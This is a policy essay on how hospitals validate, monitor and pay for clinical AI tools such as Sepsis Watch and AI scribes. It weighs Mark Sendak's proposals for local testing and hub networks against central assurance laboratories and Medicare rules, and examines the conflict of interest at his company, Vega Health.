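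Joyce and colleagues go further, asking the hospital, before launch, to set safety thresholds, name the person who makes the final decision, plan how to pause the tool, and prepare a substitute workflow. If Duke switched off Sepsis Watch, for example, its nurses would lose the list showing which doctors to call. The hospital might have to go back to a bedside score such as NEWS and find someone else to track overdue treatment.

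Few published cases show a hospital withdrawing a tool because monitoring detected a decline in its performance. The 2023 editorial counts two decommissions at the University of Wisconsin, but the hospital's own account, *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, calls them retirements, a term it uses for tools the hospital no longer needed, not for tools it removed because of errors or poor performance.

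Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* describes a clearer failure. Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual care navigator that was supposed to direct patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and nine times out of ten it sent them to urgent or emergency care although another option would have suited them better. Basic monitoring of use and output would reveal both problems.

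John Muir Health in California, by contrast, kept some AI pilots despite poor adoption and disappointing outcomes because the companies were still improving them. That may be reasonable for a pilot, but without a deadline or a minimum result, a hospital can wait indefinitely for the next version.

### Tools that write text

Sendak's scheme suits tools that output a risk score, but it needs some changes for tools that write text. AI scribes, a common example, draft visit notes from recordings. Sendak told the senators that scribes could relieve clinicians of paperwork and could be validated, but he did not explain how to validate them. Hasan and Sendak's slides list tools that draft visit notes and patient messages among the products a hospital should register, but include no separate measures for them.

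His three steps still make sense for a scribe. A hospital can run it on old recordings, then on current visits without filing the notes, and then monitor it in use. But PPV and sensitivity don't describe the quality of a note well. A scribe might invent a symptom, leave out an allergy or list a drug that the patient stopped taking years ago, and some of these errors could do much more harm than others. Joyce and colleagues add that the confident wording of language models can lead users to rely on them too much.

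Somebody therefore has to compare notes with recordings, which takes time. If 1% of notes contain a dangerous error, a reviewer who checks 100 random notes has about a 37% chance of finding none. The reviewer would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and would have to start again whenever the company made a major change to the model. Joyce and colleagues mention quicker methods, such as feedback buttons and using one AI system to check another. These could help reviewers decide which notes to read first, but doctors can't use a feedback button to report errors they missed.

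Doctors' corrections can also hide a scribe's mistakes, much as treatment hides a sepsis tool's successes. If a doctor deletes an invented symptom before signing the note, the final record makes the scribe look more accurate than it was. This is easier to fix than the sepsis problem, because the hospital can keep the drafts and count the corrections. But a low count could mean that the drafts are good or that doctors are signing them without reading them.

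## Who should do the testing and who should pay

At the February 2024 hearing, Senator Bill Cassidy, a gastroenterologist, asked the witnesses how the government should regulate AI. People had suggested to him that AI could check AI, that courts could settle it case by case, or that a body such as the American College of Cardiology could vouch for the tools in its field. Sendak replied that third-party testing was "necessary but not sufficient" and that every healthcare organisation had to be able to govern AI locally. "That seems impossible," Cassidy said. Sendak began to say that hospitals already govern the quality of their own care, but Cassidy told him that "the small little rural hospital isn't going to do it" and moved on to the next witness.

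Sendak had already conceded much of this earlier in the same Senate Finance Committee hearing, when he told Senator Carper that Duke's approach, in which the health system pays for its own engineers, data scientists and project managers, works but "is not scalable". He did not think every organisation should attempt it. He said most have very thin or negative margins and depend entirely on their EHR vendor for technical help.

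### What hospitals can afford

Sendak's cost figure comes from a Duke tool that identifies patients at high risk of needing dialysis. He and his colleagues reported in 2019 that developing, validating and integrating the tool cost $220,000. At that price, putting one tool into each of the roughly 6,200 US hospitals would cost about $1.4 billion. A hospital that buys a finished tool should pay less, since it doesn't have to develop it. But the $220,000 figure doesn't separate testing from the other work, and it excludes the years of monitoring that follow.

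Much of the expense is getting usable data out of the EHR, which a hospital can spread over several tools. Suppose the data connections cost $200,000 and each test costs another $20,000. A hospital would pay $220,000 to test one tool, but only $40,000 per tool to test ten. Small hospitals with few tools therefore pay the most per tool, which is why Sendak wants public money for infrastructure as well as for the tools themselves.

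The best national figures on who tests come from a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, which Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs* in 2025. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias, MedTech Dive reported. So about four in ten of all the hospitals used models and had checked their accuracy locally. Hospitals with high margins, hospitals that built their own models and members of larger systems were more likely to test, according to Healthcare Dive.

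Use has grown since then. The federal health IT office, ASTP/ONC (2025), reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, with lower rates among small, rural and independent hospitals. Most hospitals that used it evaluated it, but fewer evaluated all or most of their models.

Sendak's own estimate is much gloomier. In an interview, *Closing the Digital Divide with Mark Sendak* (Guelich, 2025), he guessed that 90% of hospitals and community health centres were "flying blind" when they bought and governed AI. His guess needn't contradict the survey, since a hospital can report that it tests its models and still test them badly. He also described a health centre whose staff received a disclosure form for vendors to fill in and said they wouldn't "even know what the answers mean" if a vendor completed it.

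But Sendak wants hospitals to put more effort into testing some tools than others. He told Guelich he felt strongly about local tests for models that predict whether a patient has a condition, but an AI scribe might not need a formal evaluation if it saves a doctor work in the evenings and makes her happier. Skipping the evaluation would save money, though a doctor's satisfaction is weak evidence that the notes are accurate.

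### Hubs for smaller hospitals

Sendak has publicly proposed a hub-and-spoke network as an answer to Cassidy's problem. Hospitals with experience of AI, the hubs, would help less experienced ones, the spokes, to choose, test and monitor tools. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which Sendak co-wrote, adds universities, insurers, law firms and technology companies to the possible hubs. A community hospital that wanted a sepsis tool could get technical help from a hospital that already runs one and legal help elsewhere, and a coordinating centre would put it in touch with both.

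The precedent he cites most often is the federal programme that helped doctors and hospitals adopt EHRs. Congress funded both the purchase of the systems and the work of 62 regional extension centres, which gave practical help to small and rural providers. By 2014, 89% of the providers that took part had adopted all or part of an EHR, against 58% of those that didn't, according to Gulamali and colleagues. Some of that gap probably arose because the practices that signed up for help already wanted an EHR. The comparison with AI is also loose, because an extension centre could finish its work once the EHR was running, but a hub would have to help with monitoring for as long as the hospital used the tool.

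The Health AI Partnership has been trying the idea since 2024 with four community health centres and one community hospital. Two sites chose AI scribes, two chose tools from their EHR vendor and one chose an FDA-approved device. Partnership staff meet with each site several times a month. Gulamali and colleagues had no results from the pilot's evaluation when they published in October 2025, and they acknowledge that five sites are very few compared with 6,200 hospitals and 1,500 community health centres.

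They also recommend that each spoke have a project manager, an IT team, an analytics team, a clinician to champion the tool and a senior executive to sponsor it. A hub or an outside firm could supply some of these people. A rural hospital with a few dozen beds might still struggle to fill the remaining roles, so hubs only partly solve Cassidy's problem.

Sendak now sounds less confident in the non-profit version. He told Cowan and Co Ting Keh (2026), in *Meet the co-founder of Vega Health*, that the partnership had built a real community but "couldn't crack the last-mile implementation", because sharing best practices was not enough. He was by then selling an alternative, which gave him a reason to criticise the partnership, but he had also helped to build it.

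### The case for central laboratories

Other witnesses at the hearing wanted outside laboratories to do more of the testing. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, supported a network of assurance laboratories that would write standards and evaluate some tools for hospitals that could not afford to do it themselves. Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor and researcher at Berkeley, wanted developers to prove their tools' accuracy on independent data, overall and for groups such as Black and rural patients. A laboratory can check accuracy using only a tool's predictions, so the developer keeps its trade secrets.

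A laboratory with records from many hospitals could measure a tool's sensitivity both overall and for each group of patients. A small emergency department like Green would struggle to measure overall sensitivity in a short trial, and could not measure it separately for each group. Obermeyer disclosed that he had co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that offers a free service of this kind with money from philanthropies.

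Sendak gave Senator Thune several reasons for preferring hubs. If one hub goes offline, another can take over. Hubs can try different methods and copy what works, and the developer of a niche product can start with a few interested hospitals without first persuading a national gatekeeper. He wrote that central testing "does not scale", because thousands of hospitals need to validate tools and the number of products is growing exponentially.

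The last argument is weak. If 6,200 hospitals each use ten tools drawn from a pool of 100, a central laboratory would have to run 100 tests, while the hospitals would have to run 62,000 between them. Growth in the number of products makes local testing harder too. The argument works only if every hospital needs its own result, and the evidence for that is the variation between hospitals, not their number. His worry about gatekeepers is more persuasive, but it applies to a laboratory that decides which tools may be sold, not to one that only publishes its findings.

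Sendak and the supporters of laboratories agree more than his answer to Thune suggests. He had told Cassidy that outside tests were necessary, and Mello said that some of the review must happen inside each hospital, where staff can see how a tool fits into their work. A sensible division would have laboratories measure accuracy on large and varied groups of patients, while hospitals check their data feeds, set the alarm threshold and run the silent trial. Hospitals would then have less to do, though still too much for some without a hub.

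Cassidy also pointed out to Obermeyer that a developer would have to repeat the test after every update. Obermeyer thought continuous monitoring could deal with this. But a central laboratory would need a steady supply of recent patient data to monitor a tool continuously, and the hospitals using the tool hold much of the relevant data.

### Medicare rules and payment

The government has the most influence over hospitals through Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, because few hospitals can do without its money. To receive it, hospitals must meet the programme's conditions of participation. Sendak told the senators that these conditions could include the Health AI Partnership's practices, and Mello similarly suggested requiring a plan for vetting and monitoring AI. In *Comment on “The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending”* (2024),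 Sendak, Gulamali and Balu proposed that federal certification of health IT and private accreditation could both promote local validation.

Gulamali and colleagues are more cautious about timing. They argue that if the government requires local validation before it helps hospitals do it, poorer hospitals will not be able to use AI at all. This concern is fair, but until the help arrives, some of those hospitals will use tools that nobody has tested on their patients, which is what Sendak set out to prevent. A rule could apply first to high-risk tools and to hospitals that already have the staff to test them.

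In his answer to Senator Grassley, Sendak also proposed that hospitals regularly report how their AI tools perform, and that the agency running Medicare cut a hospital's payment if a tool stops producing value there. The testing infrastructure would have separate funding.

The present payment system often rewards hospitals for treating complications rather than preventing them. Where insurers pay for each service, a tool that prevents sepsis may reduce a hospital's income. Duke avoided this problem for chronic disease through its accountable care organisation, a group of providers that shares in the savings when its patients' care costs less. Algorithms identify high-risk patients, and specialists review their records and advise their primary care doctors. The organisation pays for the technology and the specialists' time, an arrangement that Sendak said had lasted more than eight years.

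But if payment depended on a hospital's own measurements, the hospital would lose money by reporting a decline in a tool's performance. It might also lose money when the tool worked, since preventing cases can lower the tool's measured PPV. Obermeyer's version avoids some of these problems. Medicare would announce a price in advance, based on cost-effectiveness, and pay it only for tools that met targets for accuracy and equity on independent data. A hospital could not influence that test, but the result would not show whether its nurses responded to the alarms. Medicare would probably need both kinds of evidence, plus an auditor to check the hospital's own measurements.

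The guidance available to hospitals by 2026 was mostly voluntary. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. It includes local validation and monitoring but leaves them "to be flexibly interpreted", in CHAI's words. Under the guidance, hospitals should also use contract negotiations to discuss who will do the monitoring, according to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*.

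The Joint Commission followed this with a voluntary certification in June 2026. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, the certification assesses an organisation's governance, not individual AI products. A certified hospital could still have a poor sepsis tool. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) was the first health system to earn it, and is a New Jersey network rather than the kind of small rural hospital Cassidy had in mind.

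In December 2025 ASTP/ONC proposed a rule that would remove its "model card" requirements, which make developers of certified health IT give details of the predictive tools they supply with it. The office says the wider package of changes would reduce burden and costs for developers and providers. The Joint Commission, however, advises hospitals to request model cards from vendors and to test on local data, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026). If the rule takes effect, hospitals will have to negotiate for information that developers previously had to provide by law, and small hospitals have the least bargaining power.

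Sendak had expected little from the federal government, and in May 2025 he told Guelich that support for hospitals would probably fall to the states. He launched a company five months later.

### Vega Health

Sendak's company, Vega Health, tests and monitors AI tools for hospitals that can't do it themselves. It started with $4 million from Bessemer Venture Partners and about a dozen models from Duke, including Sepsis Watch. Vega installs a platform at the hospital, connects it to the EHR and other data, and runs the models on the hospital's own patients, so that managers can compare how the models perform there before they buy (Fierce Healthcare, *Vega Health launches out of stealth*). After the purchase, Vega takes the same four kinds of measurement as Sendak's group at Duke and advises the hospital on whether to keep paying.

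CAP Today reports that hospitals pay an annual subscription for the platform and that Vega shares the revenue from each tool with its makers. Vega also sends the makers its evaluations for free, which is useful because inventors rarely find out how their models perform elsewhere.

Sepsis Watch shows why Sendak thought inventors needed such a company. After about ten years of work and a multimillion-dollar federal grant to commercialise it, only two health systems were using it. He told Cowan and Co Ting Keh that the first attempt to introduce it outside Duke had "faltered" because of everything around the technology, not the technology itself. This supports his case for help with implementation. It also means that a model can pass an accuracy test at a new hospital and still fail there, so the comparison Vega offers before purchase can only partly show whether a tool will work there.

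When Vega launched, Sendak told Axios that it was "impossible" for every organisation to do this work on its own (*Durham startup wants to help health care systems navigate AI*). Cassidy had used the same word to him 20 months earlier. Fierce Healthcare also reported Sendak's view that the owner of a model should monitor it, because most health systems lack the expertise.

This can fit with his call for every organisation to govern AI locally, if governing means making the decisions rather than doing the calculations. A hospital doesn't need its own statisticians to decide that 30 alarms a day is too many. In 2024 he asked companies to provide hospitals with training and technical help for monitoring. In his answers to the senators, the hospital took the measurements with the company's support, but in 2025 he has the company take them and the hospital receive the results.

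A hospital that can't interpret a vendor's disclosure form will struggle to challenge the vendor's monitoring report. If the vendor attributes a fall in PPV to successful prevention, someone at the hospital has to be able to ask how it knows. Otherwise the committee that is supposed to govern the tool will approve whatever the vendor recommends.

### A seller that judges its own products

Vega earns money when hospitals adopt the tools in its marketplace, and it also tells them whether those tools work. If it finds that a tool has failed, it can lose its share of the income. The tool's inventor can lose income too, and Vega depends on that inventor for more products. Sendak has an additional stake in Sepsis Watch, which he helped build and now sells.

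The company says it will monitor performance "objectively", and it has described some safeguards. Developers pay nothing to list a product, and their non-exclusive licences let them sell it elsewhere. Sendak told CAP Today that he avoids choosing which products to promote based on relationships or potential revenue. He told Axios that Vega would advise customers to stop using AI that doesn't help.

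Because listing is free, developers can't buy a place in the marketplace. The other safeguards are mostly promises about how Vega will behave, and Vega still earns money from a tool that stays in use. It has better incentives than a company with a single product, because it can replace a bad tool with another from its range and keep the subscription. But a young company that needs its first large contracts will find it hard to tell a customer that none of the tools it offers work.

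There seems to be no independent published evidence yet on whether Vega's tests are accurate or whether its customers' patients do better. In the June 2026 interview, Sendak said that community hospitals had been a more receptive market than he expected, and that Vega was honest with customers when AI was the wrong solution. He gave no figures for accuracy, outcomes or tools withdrawn. The interviewers were Vega's other co-founder and a partner at Bessemer, which financed Vega.

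Sendak's public proposals could also benefit his business. Gulamali and colleagues ask for public investment in hubs and count technology firms among the candidates, so some of that money could go to companies like Vega. Their paper appeared in the month Vega launched and does not list the company among the authors' affiliations. The argument for hubs may still be right, and Sendak was making it well before he founded Vega, but legislators who hear it from him should know about the connection.

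The best remedy is for hospitals to have a third party audit their tools, an option Sendak mentioned to the senators in 2024. A Vega customer could set its own minimum performance before the first test, keep the raw alerts and outcomes, and pay someone with no share in the sales to recalculate a sample of the results every year. It could also ask Vega to include a tool from outside the marketplace in the comparison, such as the one built into its EHR. Small hospitals would need help paying for the audit, and that help would be a good use of the public money Sendak asked for.
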